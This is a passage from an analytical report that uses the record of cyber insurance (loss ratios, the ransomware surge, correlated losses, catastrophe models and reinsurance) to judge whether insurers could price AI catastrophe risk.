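| Safeguard, premium cut in half | $2,500 | $5,000 | 50% |

The loss ratio is lowest when the insurer gives no discount for better security. A ratio of 29% could therefore mean that an insurer is good at finding safe clients, or at making clients safer, but passes on little of the saving. This would support the view that insurers can recognise good security, but it would also fit Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that the client's investment mostly benefits the insurer.

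### Insured firms in Germany

Trout and colleagues also cite what they call a survey of German businesses, in which losses to insured firms rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Their source, the Allianz report, attributes the first number to insurance industry figures and does not call it a survey. The two numbers also measure different things, since the first is for the "loss impact" of firms with cyber insurance and the second is for the economic impact of cyber crime.

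This difference could account for much of the gap. An estimate of the economic impact of cyber crime may include kinds of harm that policies do not cover. If the insurance figure counts payments by insurers, policy limits would also hold it down. Suppose a firm with a €10m limit suffers an €8m loss in one year and a €28m loss four years later. Its loss has grown by 250%, but the insurer's payment has grown by only 25%, from €8m to €10m.

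Risk & Insurance calls the result a "resilience gap" of more than three to one, which is the ratio of the two growth rates. If both kinds of loss had started at 100, they would have ended at 170 and 350, a ratio of about two to one. The growth rates also don't account for changes in the number or size of insured firms.

Allianz attributes the gap to policyholders' greater awareness of the risk, their precautions, and insurers' help with preventing and handling incidents. But firms that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful from the start, and an insurer that rejects badly protected applicants makes its clients look safer without changing anyone's behaviour. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow similar firms before and after they bought insurance. Allianz notes that insurers required many of the precautions as a condition of cover, so if insurance did make German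 firms safer, these requirements may have mattered more than the price.

### Charging for activity and refusing cover

Trout accepts that insurers lose an important tool when premiums depend only on size and sector, but he argues that such premiums can still restrain risky activity. He cites cyber insurers' profits and controlled total loss ratios as evidence that their proxies work. Schwarcz and Wolff come close to agreeing when they write that crude measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent.

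But an insurer can collect the right total in premiums without discouraging risky activity. The retailer's premium of $4,964 is about 0.01% of its $50m revenue, and no retailer would turn away customers or close its website to save part of that. Cyber premiums also tend to grow more slowly than the client does. In the asset-based schedule described earlier, a company that doubles its assets pays on average about 26% more. These prices may be right for cyber risk. A catastrophe premium for an AI developer could be far larger relative to revenue and change its plans, but cyber insurance provides no example of a premium having that effect.

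Insurers could at least measure activity better. One company may have an internal AI tool for summarising documents while another with the same revenue runs fleets of autonomous customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge by actual use, such as the volume of requests a client sends to a model. They compare this to car insurance priced by how much a customer drives. Light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, but a careful heavy user would still pay as much as a careless one unless the insurer also assessed its safeguards.

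Insurers can also make clients take care by refusing cover to those without certain safeguards. Trout includes this among the standard tools against moral hazard. Cyber insurers now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers need to know less to set a requirement than to set a discount. They have to be confident that the safeguard is worth its cost, but they don't need to estimate how much it reduces expected losses.

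The earlier example of two developers shows how requiring safeguards could replace accurate pricing. A flat premium gave Firm B no reason to buy the safeguard. If the law required insurance and every insurer demanded the safeguard, B would have to buy it or stop the insured activity. In a voluntary market, B could go uninsured or look for a less demanding insurer. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters struggle to insist on good security when competition for clients is strong. They believe an earlier agreement on multi-factor authentication could have made the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 less severe. They want reinsurers to enforce minimum standards on the insurers they cover.

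Insurers that require security controls still need to inspect them, because a client can meet a requirement on paper and leave its forgotten accounts unprotected. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers have struggled both to check that clients maintain the required controls and to work out which controls matter most. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying what clients claimed. Continuous scans now fill part of this gap, but they mostly find weaknesses visible from outside a client's network.

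An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the policy's conditions. When the loss is the client's own, the refusal punishes the client that misled the insurer. With liability insurance for a catastrophe, a refusal could leave victims without compensation, especially if the developer could not pay them itself.

The strongest case for cyber insurers is therefore that they can help spread a safeguard once most experts agree it works and insurers can check for it at a reasonable cost. This is a useful form of regulation, but a company that already meets the minimum gets no reward for doing better unless its premium also falls. Insurers would find it harder to regulate frontier developers this way, because there is little agreement on which safeguards to require beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. An insurer could demand that a developer test its models, but it would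 still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

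## Have cyber insurers charged enough overall?

An insurer that can't tell careful clients from careless ones may still collect the right amount in total. Trout thinks cyber insurers have generally done so, and he counts this in favour of insuring AI catastrophe. His main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims.

### What counts as a healthy ratio

Trout puts the usual target for the loss ratio between 40% and 60%. If the ratio is above 90%, the insurer charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims. A ratio below 40% suggests that the insurer charges so much that rivals could undercut it. Insurers also use the combined ratio, which adds their expenses to the claims. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) cites an estimate by the broker Howden that the global combined ratio for cyber insurance has averaged 70%. That leaves a profit of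 30 cents on each dollar of premium.

American insurers report their cyber premiums and claims every year to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The table leaves out foreign insurers. Total premiums, including foreign insurers' sales in the United States, were $9.46bn in 2025.

| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.89bn | 2.6m | $730 | 32.4% |
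| 2018 | $2.03bn | 3.0m | $680 | 35.3% |
| 2019 | $2.26bn | 3.3m | $680 | 44.6% |
| 2020 | $2.75bn | 4.0m | $690 | 66.9% |
| 2021 | $4.83bn | 3.7m | $1,290 | 66.4% |
| 2022 | $7.26bn | 3.9m | $1,860 | 43% |
| 2023 | $7.25bn | 4.4m | $1,660 | 41.6% |
| 2024 | $7.08bn | 4.4m | $1,620 | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.46bn | 5.8m | $1,280 | 53% |

The loss ratios up to 2021 are averages for the 20 largest groups, from NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022). The 2022 figure is from the rating agency Fitch, as reported by Carrier Management (2023), and covers only standalone cyber policies. The 2023 figure is AM Best's, from Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. The last two ratios are from Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, which describes the newest edition of NAIC's report.

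The premium per policy is only a rough guide to prices. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that most policies are now endorsements, which add a little cyber cover to another policy. In 2024 endorsements were 55% of policies and brought in 4% of premiums. When insurers sell more of them, the average premium falls even if no client gets a lower price.

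The 2025 loss ratio may also turn out to be too low. Claims from lawsuits against policyholders take longer to settle than claims for policyholders' own losses, and AM Best found that the lawsuit claims were rising by 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). AM Best also attributed the year's premium growth to one insurer, Beazley, which moved a block of business to the United States from an offshore company.

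Still, the market as a whole collected more in premiums than it owed in claims in every one of the nine years to 2023. Fitch calculated an average loss ratio of 48% for standalone policies over that period, including the two worst years, and called this highly profitable, according to Insurance Journal's *Fitch* (2024).

### Did insurers price in the big attacks?

Trout's case rests on what happened after large incidents. In 2017 two pieces of malicious software, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60m and $3bn respectively. The loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn, and early reports showed no substantial price rises afterwards. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in incidents of this size. He adds that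 even among the American insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

The cyber market's low loss ratio in 2017 doesn't show that premiums were high enough to pay for an attack like NotPetya. American insurers wrote $1.89bn of cyber premiums that year, and at a loss ratio of 32.4%, their claims came to about $610m. NotPetya's $3bn loss was far larger, so most of it must have fallen on insurers outside these figures or on other kinds of insurance, such as property policies.

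CrowdStrike is a better example. Cyber premiums worldwide were nearly $15bn in 2024, so the outage cost insurers between 3% and 10% of a year's premiums. The American loss ratio rose by seven points that year and stayed within Trout's target range. Prices did not rise, but that may not be because insurers had allowed for the loss. Prices have kept falling through two years of rising loss ratios, which suggests that competition can hold them down whether or not insurers had allowed for a loss.

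### The ransomware surge

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. By 2020 attackers often also stole the data and threatened to publish it, so a company with good backups could still face a ransom demand. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020.

Nobody measured the increase in attacks well. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) cites one source for 62% growth since 2019 and another for 400% growth in 2020 alone. The insurers' losses are clearer. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* reports that the average loss ratio rose by 9 points in 2019 and by 22 more in 2020, and that the ratio on standalone policies reached 73%. Three of the four largest groups had ratios above 85% in 2020, including AIG, whose ratio was 101% that year and 131% the next.

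Insurers were slow to raise premiums. The average premium per policy hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, while the loss ratio nearly doubled. In a survey, brokers reported price rises of 10–30% in the last quarter of 2020. Renewal prices rose another 18% on average in early 2021. By 2022 the average premium per policy was 2.7 times its 2020 level, and Schwarcz and Wolff write that many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled.

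Insurers also reduced the cover they sold. In some industries they cut limits from $10m to $5m, and during 2021 they often offered only $1m to $3m, even to existing clients. They raised deductibles and put sublimits on ransomware. To keep its old level of cover, a company had to buy extra policies from other insurers, and NAIC noted that those insurers were charging almost as much as the first one. A client whose premium doubled while its limit halved was paying four times as much for each dollar of cover.

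The loss ratio nevertheless stayed at 66% in 2021, partly because insurers count premiums as earned gradually over the policy year. An insurer that sells a one-year policy on 1 October has earned a quarter of the premium by the end of December. American insurers sold $4.83bn of cyber cover in 2021 but earned $3.6bn in premiums. Claims also rose by almost half, from roughly $1.6bn in 2020 to roughly $2.4bn in 2021, calculated by multiplying earned premiums by the loss ratio.

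The ratio then fell sharply, to between 40% and 50% for 2022 to 2024, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. If insurers earned about $6bn in premiums in 2022, the average of what they sold that year and the year before, claims were between $2.4bn and $3bn, probably no lower than in 2021. The market recovered because insurers charged more, while claims stayed high. *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* cites a similar finding by the broker Aon, which linked an especially large improvement among big clients to higher premiums per policy.

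With the market profitable again, insurers began to compete on price. Howden estimated in 2025 that global cyber prices had fallen 22% from their peak in mid-2022.

### Was the pandemic to blame?

Trout treats the surge as a side effect of COVID-19. Companies rushed to send their staff home and opened their networks to remote access before securing it. Attackers also exploited people's fear and their reliance on official advice, which could be faked. On this view, cyber insurers priced cyber risk properly but, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee a pandemic. AM Best gives a similar account of remote working, according to Reinsurance News, and NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) refers to a "post-COVID surge" in ransomware.

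Schwarcz and Wolff's dates don't fit this explanation well, because 2019 ended before the lockdowns began. The annual figures give each side some support. The loss ratio was already rising in 2019, but at 44.6% it was still near the bottom of Trout's target range, and an insurer could reasonably have thought it had been overcharging before. Most of the increase came in 2020, but yearly figures can't show how much of that came before the lockdowns.

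Later events are harder to reconcile with a temporary shock. Loss ratios came down, but American insurers' total cyber premiums were more than three times as high in 2024 as in 2019, and the average premium per policy was more than twice as high. These figures conflict with Trout's argument that premiums, as well as loss ratios, have returned to their pre-pandemic levels. NAIC also wrote in 2024 that the market had not returned to the softer conditions of the years before the pandemic.

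If insurers had charged their average 2020 premium on every policy in force in 2023, their loss ratio that year would have been around 100% instead of 41.6%, by a rough calculation. The actual ratio implies claims of about $3bn, and premiums at the 2020 average would also have come to about $3bn. This may overstate the effect of higher premiums, because some clients were probably larger or bought broader cover than in 2020, though many also had lower limits. Ransomware attacks rose sharply again in 2023, and the number of claims for policyholders' own losses rose by 50%, according to Risk & Insurance.

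The pandemic probably made the surge faster and worse, but ransomware was a growing business both before and after it. Either way, a company or regulator watching cyber premiums in 2019 would have seen almost no sign of the surge. Trout is right that few other institutions foresaw the pandemic, which is a fair defence of the insurers, but it doesn't make the 2019 premiums any more informative. This matters for AI because the people who want premiums to measure AI risk are mostly worried about dangers that nobody has seen before.

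### Prices in late 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, American cyber insurance prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row. NAIC calls this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", when losses and prices both rose. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, made the same comparison and added that the price cuts were getting larger.

Prices were still falling in the autumn. Snape (2026) suggests in *Cyber rates keep falling* that they may be close to their floor, because loss ratios are rising and clients find it harder to win reductions. The figures support this: with the same claims, insurers could have cut prices by about 30% at the 2023 loss ratio and kept the ratio below 60%, but by only about 12% at the 2025 ratio.

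AI-assisted attacks do not appear to have raised prices so far. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has said that AI has increased cyber risk tenfold, and he has repeatedly warned about Anthropic's AI model Mythos. Sellers reported in October that insurers' rates did not reflect these warnings (*Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that attacks have become more common. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Channel NewsAsia's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed a significant number of them to AI. But these are two short periods at one broker, and a count of incidents doesn't show what they cost. In 2024, American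 insurers closed nearly three claims without payment for each one they paid.

If claims across the whole market doubled at 2025 prices, the loss ratio would reach 106%. Insurers may have good reasons not to expect anything close to that, such as better security among their clients. Or they may be repeating what they did in 2019, when they kept prices steady until the claims arrived. The loss ratios don't yet show which is true, because NAIC's figures stop at the end of 2025 and any losses from autumn 2026 will first appear in next year's edition.

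### Disasters that have not happened yet

Loss ratios are a good test of prices for losses that occur every year. They are a poor test for rare disasters, because most periods do not contain one. If an event has a yearly chance p, and each year is independent of the others, then:

chance of no event in n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the event happens on average | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 25 years |
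|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 82% | 60% |
| Once in 100 years | 90% | 78% |
| Once in 250 years | 96% | 90% |

Suppose an insurer collects $100m a year, pays $45m in ordinary claims and spends $35m on expenses. In a year without a disaster, it makes $20m and has a loss ratio of 45%, which is in the healthy range. But its policies would also cost it $3bn in a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected cost of that disaster is $30m a year, so on average the insurer loses $10m a year. Although it has charged nothing for the disaster, it has a 90% chance of getting through a decade with excellent results.

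A more careful rival would have to charge at least $110m for the same policies to break even, before allowing for profit or the capital it needs to hold. For most of that decade it would look overpriced and lose clients to the first insurer. The usual target loss ratio of 40–60% can also be misleading, because an insurer exposed to rare disasters needs lower ratios in quiet years to pay for the bad one. A ratio that is healthy for car insurance could be much too high for such an insurer.

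The cyber record is too short to rule out even fairly frequent disasters. A disaster with a 28% chance of happening each year would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in nine years, the length of the series in the table. Counting from 1997, when the market began, a disaster with a yearly chance of about 10% would also have about a 5% chance of not appearing. The early years are less relevant, since companies now depend far more on shared software and cloud services.

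This doesn't show that cyber insurers undercharge for catastrophe. They could be charging the right amount or even too much, since we would expect good results in either case. Trout is correct that the market has been profitable, but when disasters are rare, that is nearly as likely to happen if he is wrong about the pricing as if he is right.

### What the insurers were charging for

The evidence is strongest on ordinary claims. American cyber insurers receive tens of thousands of them a year, so they find out quickly when they have charged too little. After 2020 they took about two years to correct their premiums. An insurer of AI catastrophe might have no claims for decades and then one larger than all the premiums it had ever collected, which would leave it no chance to correct its prices at the next renewal.

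Even for ordinary claims, loss ratios compare premiums only with the losses insurers agreed to pay. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers owe their profits partly to careful policy terms, including extensive exclusions and sublimits for catastrophes. Policies cover about 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. If that share held across all claims, insured companies lost nearly twice as much in 2025 as they paid in premiums. Total premiums would then be far too low an estimate of the harm from cyber attacks that year, even though insurers seem to have charged enough for the losses they covered.

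Cyber insurers also improved their results after 2020 partly by cutting limits and adding sublimits. If a law required AI developers to carry a high fixed limit and banned sublimits, their insurers could respond to bad news only by raising premiums or withdrawing the cover.

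## How do cyber insurers handle losses that strike many clients at once?

An insurer pays for one client's disaster out of the premiums of clients that had no large losses that year. This stops working when a single event strikes most of them together. A flaw in a common operating system can shut down a law firm and a car factory on the same morning, whereas a fire in one warehouse does not make a fire in another city more likely. Insurers call the risk of such simultaneous losses accumulation risk. They hold capital against it, pass some of it to reinsurers and investors, and limit what each policy can pay.

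### Why a larger pool may not be safer

Let σ be the standard deviation of one client's yearly loss, which measures how far the loss tends to stray from its average. Suppose an insurer has n clients with the same σ, and every pair of losses has the same correlation, ρ. Then:

variance of the average loss = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

The formula comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². As n grows, (1 − ρ) ÷ n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss, the square root of this variance.

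| Number of clients | Independent losses (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated losses (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.38σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.24σ |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.23σ |
| 100,000 | 0.003σ | 0.22σ |

With 1,000 clients, a correlation of 0.05 makes the average about seven times as variable. Adding another 99,000 clients hardly helps.

In the Gen Re example, 2% of 10,000 clients claim each year, and the average claim is $250,000. A correlation of 0.05 between clients means that once one client has claimed, the chance that any other claims in the same year rises from 2% to about 7%. If every claim is for exactly $250,000, this correlation leaves expected claims at $50m but raises their standard deviation from $3.5m to $78m.

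If the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations of its losses, it needs about $10m for independent losses and $235m for correlated ones. If investors want an extra 5% a year on that capital, the risk load per policy rises from about $50 to nearly $1,200. Each client's expected loss is still $5,000. The client pays more because of what it has in common with the insurer's other clients, so this part of the premium doesn't measure the client's own safety.

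Even $235m may be far too little. A correlation of 0.05 could mean that the claim rate swings between almost nothing and 5% or more from year to year. It could also mean that 1.8% of clients claim in 199 years out of 200, and 46% claim in the other year. Claims in that year would total $1.15bn, and the insurer would have only its capital and $150m of premiums to pay them. There is also a 95% chance that no such year would occur in the insurer's first ten, so it could easily remain unaware of the risk.

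### Correlation inside a firm and across firms

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes between failures that hit many computers inside one firm and failures that hit many firms at once. A dishonest employee can damage much of an employer's network but rarely touches anyone else's, so insider attacks have high correlation within a firm and low correlation across firms. Worms and viruses can have high correlation both within and across firms. The Mydoom virus, for example, infected an estimated million computers around the world within five days.

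A firm has more reason to buy insurance if its computers tend to fail together. A company with 5,000 computers that break down one at a time can treat the repairs as a routine expense, but it may need help if they all stop at once. The premium depends on whether failures also hit many firms at once, because that affects how much capital the insurer needs. Insider attacks are a good risk to insure because they can disable many computers at one firm without affecting others. A worm can also spread between firms, so it creates strong demand for cover that is expensive for insurers to supply.

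Böhme and Kataria estimated both correlations from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. These data were better than the anecdotes used in earlier work, but the estimates were rough. Honeypots also record attacks rather than losses, and two firms that face the same attack may have very different losses if only one has updated its software.

An AI insurance mandate would also face a simpler problem, which is that there are few frontier developers to pool. If five developers have independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss per developer is 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single developer's loss. That is twice the figure for a very large pool in which losses have a correlation of 0.05.

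### When losses have heavy tails

The variance formula works only if losses have a finite variance, and some heavy-tailed losses do not. When losses follow a power law, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is below 2, and the average is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

For stable distributions, a family of curves that includes the bell curve at α = 2, the effect of pooling has an exact formula:

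spread of the average of n independent losses = n^(1/α − 1) × spread of one loss

| α | Spread of the average of 1,000 losses, relative to one loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |

When the tail index α is 1, pooling does not reduce the insurer's risk, even if the losses are independent. When α is below 1, pooling increases the risk, because each new client adds another chance of a loss far larger than all the others combined.

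Real insurers' losses are finite because policies have limits and an insurer's owners can lose only what they have invested. *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models insurers in this position. In the model, an insurer can be worse off pooling a few heavy-tailed risks, even though it would be better off pooling a great many. Each insurer gains from joining a reinsurance pool only if enough others join. The market can therefore fail to offer cover even when it has enough capital, and a central agency might be able to solve this by bringing insurers together.

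It is hard to tell whether cyber losses are too heavy-tailed for pooling to help. The 921 incidents described earlier had an average loss of $7.84m and a median of $250,000. A Pareto curve, the standard heavy-tailed curve, with that average and median would have an α of about 1.02, very close to the point where pooling stops helping. But a lognormal curve can also match both figures, and its variance is finite, so pooling would work, though slowly. An insurer without policy limits would then need nearly 100,000 independent losses to bring the standard deviation of their average down to 10% of the expected loss.

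### How a catastrophe model works

Claims records are of little use for estimating losses from events that have not happened, so insurers simulate those events. The Cyber Industry Steering Group distinguishes correlated catastrophe losses from losses that strike clients individually, which may be frequent and small or occasional and large. Catastrophe models estimate the correlated losses by identifying which clients depend on the same technology and simulating what would happen if it failed.

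Most commercial models are hard for outsiders to inspect. *Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a simpler one that the insurer Beazley, Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re built and published together. The three firms created an imaginary portfolio of 20,000 companies that resembled the world market in size, region and industry, and wrote three malware scenarios. In each scenario, an attacker has to get into a company's network, gain higher privileges, spread to other machines and do damage. The modellers estimated how many companies the attacker would succeed against at each step.

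A company that suffers the full attack loses income while its systems are down:

loss = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage + recovery costs

For example, a company with $100m of annual revenue takes in about $274,000 a day. If it loses half of that for ten days and has a gross margin of 40%, it loses about $550,000 of income. With recovery costs of $250,000 and a deductible of $100,000, the insurer pays about $700,000. If the insurer has 1,000 such clients and the attack succeeds against 10% of them, it pays about $70m.

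The model also includes the costs to companies that stop an attack partway, and the lost income of companies whose suppliers fail. It varies outage length because some clients recover faster than others. The final step scales the result up to a world market with $14bn of premiums.

| Scenario | Insured loss | Share of yearly premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through a widely used software supplier | $28bn | 200% |
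| Malware that spreads by itself | $35bn | 247% |
| Attack on selected industries | $13bn | 92% |

The attack on selected industries causes the longest outages but the smallest total loss, because it hits fewer companies. The total depends most on how many companies are hit, which the modellers had to set by expert judgement. Raising that number by 50% raises the loss by 50%. The modellers write that they deliberately chose extreme values, and they conclude that the market would survive. Their three employers sell or arrange cyber insurance and hoped the results would reassure investors, so independent checks would be welcome, and the published assumptions at least make them possible.

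Georgiou and his co-authors give no probability for any of the scenarios because they do not think one can be estimated from current data, so they say insurers cannot use the model to set prices. A $35bn loss adds $350m a year to expected claims if it happens once in 100 years, but only $35m if it happens once in 1,000.

### Three models and one portfolio

Commercial vendors simulate many events to produce a curve that gives the chance of exceeding each size of loss. An insurer can read off, for example, the 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three leading models on the same portfolio for *Behind the Firewall* (2025). The portfolio represented a world market with $16.6bn of premiums.

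| Model | 1-in-50-year insured loss | 1-in-200-year insured loss | 1-in-200-year loss as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9bn | $45.6bn | 275% |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3bn | $24.1bn | 145% |
| Moody's | $6.7bn | $20.1bn | 121% |

The models differ even more on probability than the right-hand columns suggest. A loss of about $24bn occurs roughly once in 50 years in CyberCube's model and once in 200 years in Cyence's. A reinsurer selling cover against losses of that size would therefore estimate the annual chance of such a loss to be four times as high with CyberCube's model as with Cyence's.

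The models disagree partly for mundane reasons. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the lens* (2024) examined the same three vendors' models. According to a summary published by ICMIF, a federation of mutual and cooperative insurers, they differed mainly in how they treated clients' revenue, especially for the largest losses. Industry and country mattered less for those losses, because a very large event strikes clients of every kind. The insurer Coalition reports that when Gallagher Re tested five major models with altered inputs, such as missing company names, some estimates fell by as much as 55% or rose by as much as 35%.

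The models also suggest that insurers gain little by spreading their policies across the world. In Cyence's model, the separate 1-in-200-year losses for North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific and everywhere else add up to almost exactly the worldwide figure. In CyberCube's model, the sum is less than 3% above the worldwide figure. If disasters in different regions were independent, the worldwide figure would be far below the sum, since all four regions would hardly ever have such a bad year at once. CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* attributes the small benefit to events that cross regions, which account for most of the very large losses. Moody's model shows a little more benefit from spreading policies, with a sum about 15% above the worldwide figure.

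A manager at Cyence argues in Guy Carpenter's report that modellers learn something from each year without a major event. But they would learn very little from even a quiet decade about whether the yearly risk is 2% or 0.5%, because such a decade is likely at either rate.

The choice of model affects premiums mainly by changing how much capital insurers need. Losses of about $24bn or more add at least $500m a year to expected claims under CyberCube's model and at least $120m under Cyence's, a difference of about 2% of premiums. But to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, the insurance industry would need $25.5bn more under CyberCube's model than under Moody's. At an extra return of 5%, that capital would cost $1.3bn a year, or nearly 8% of premiums. Clients could not detect a difference of this size in their premiums, because they cannot see which model their insurer uses and global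 prices fell by 22% in three years for other reasons.

### Insured losses and economic losses

Published estimates of a cyber catastrophe range from $13bn to $3.5tn, largely because they measure different things. Trout collects several and suggests they may lie within a factor of ten of each other once the definitions match. The table adds the results above and two from Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019): the yearly figure, as reported by Insurance Journal (2019), and the figure for the costliest scenario, in which a leading operating-system provider loses customers' data.

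| Year | Loss measured | Region | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Economic, over five years | United States | Scenario | $1.0tn |
| 2018 | Economic, one year | Financial firms worldwide | 1 in 100 years | $270bn–$350bn |
| 2019 | Insured, one year | United States | 1 in 200 years | Over $16bn |
| 2019 | Insured, one event | United States | Costliest scenario | $23.8bn |
| 2023 | Economic, over five years | World | Scenario | $3.5tn |
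| 2023 | Insured, one year | United States | 1 in 250 years | $30bn |
| 2024 | Insured, one event | World | Three malware scenarios | $13bn–$35bn |
| 2025 | Insured, one year | World | 1 in 200 years, three models | $20bn–$46bn |

Trout is right about the estimates of insured losses, which are all within a factor of four of each other. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because policy limits and exclusions lower every estimate. Modellers who disagree about how much damage an attack would do can still produce similar figures for what insurers would pay.

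The $3.5tn estimate, from the Lloyd's insurance market, is for an attack on a major payments system and includes five years of lost economic growth. The highest worldwide estimate of insured losses is only 1.3% of that, though it describes a different event. Someone who used insurers' catastrophe estimates to judge the danger to society could easily be wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

### The CrowdStrike outage

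On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Georgiou et al. explain that the data in the update did not match what the program was designed to handle. Falcon has such deep access to Windows that the error crashed the whole computer, often repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that the error affected 8.5 million devices. Deleting one file solved the problem, but technicians sometimes needed physical access to the machine.

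The estimated insured losses of $400m to $1.5bn come to between $47 and $176 per device. Cover for lost income usually begins only after a waiting period. If that period is eight hours and the client's systems are back after seven, the insurer pays nothing for the interruption, even if the client lost many customers. Policies also tend to cover lost profit rather than lost revenue, and the client pays the deductible.

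The timing also limited insurers' losses. The update went out during the working day in Asia, and a fix was available by the time American offices opened. The same mistake a few hours later could have cost insurers considerably more, since about two-thirds of cyber premiums come from North America.

The outage confirmed that one supplier's mistake can cause losses in many industries at once, with no attacker involved. Guy Carpenter notes that vendors still have few tools for modelling such accidents. Its analysts call mid-sized events like this one "Kitty-Cats". The outage was a poor test of whether insurers could survive a catastrophe, because even the highest estimate of its losses is only about 7% of the lowest 1-in-200-year loss in the table of models.

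Insurers' own requirements may make simultaneous losses more likely. Cyber insurers now commonly require endpoint detection software, such as Falcon. This probably makes each client safer, but if most clients buy the software from the same few companies, a fault in one product could harm many of them at once. An insurer that made every AI developer use the same safety test could create a similar problem, since one flaw in the test could let several dangerous models through.

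AI may also make cyber losses more correlated. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help attackers find a flaw in common software and exploit it in many places before companies can fix it. Two years earlier, Georgiou and his co-authors judged that generative AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of their malware scenarios in the near term, though they allowed for attacks that reached more companies. More frequent attacks, such as those Marsh's clients reported in October, would not show whether losses are becoming more correlated. An insurer can raise its prices to pay for twice as many separate incidents, but it needs much more capital if incidents start to happen at the same time.

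### Passing the risk to reinsurers

Reinsurers carry a large part of cyber risk. Many insurers buy a quota share, a contract in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. Trout and colleagues write that insurers pass on 50% of cyber premiums. Georgiou and colleagues give the same figure for 2022, but only as an average for insurers that buy quota shares, so the share for the whole market is probably lower. They expected the average to fall to about 45% in 2024.

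Reinsurance does not reduce the total loss from a worldwide cyber disaster. A reinsurer that covers 20 cyber insurers will probably see their worst years coincide. It can diversify better by combining cyber risk with unrelated risks such as hurricanes. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, puts cyber at less than 1% of the world's property and casualty premiums. Even a $46bn cyber loss would equal around 3% of those premiums for a year. The industry could pay that if the loss did not fall too heavily on a few companies.

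A quota share reveals little about the price of catastrophe, because the reinsurer takes a share of premiums the insurer has already set. The two sides mostly bargain over the commission the reinsurer pays, which also depends on ordinary claims and expenses. Insurers can also buy reinsurance that pays only when their total claims pass a threshold. The price of that cover is much more informative, because its rate on line (the premium divided by the maximum payout) gives the highest yearly chance the reinsurer could be assigning to a loss that exhausts the cover. However, these prices are negotiated privately, so regulators and the public would learn from them only if the parties were required to report them.

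### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also pass risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if losses reach an agreed level. Until 2023 these bonds covered almost entirely natural disasters. By 1 January 2024 publicly tradable cyber bonds totalled about $415m, according to Georgiou et al. That would cover at most 2% of the 1-in-200-year loss in any of the three models.

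These bonds are the closest thing the cyber market has to a visible price for catastrophe. The interest they pay above the return on safe assets has to cover investors' expected loss and reward them for taking the risk. Traders can also revise the price every day, while most insurance premiums change once a year.

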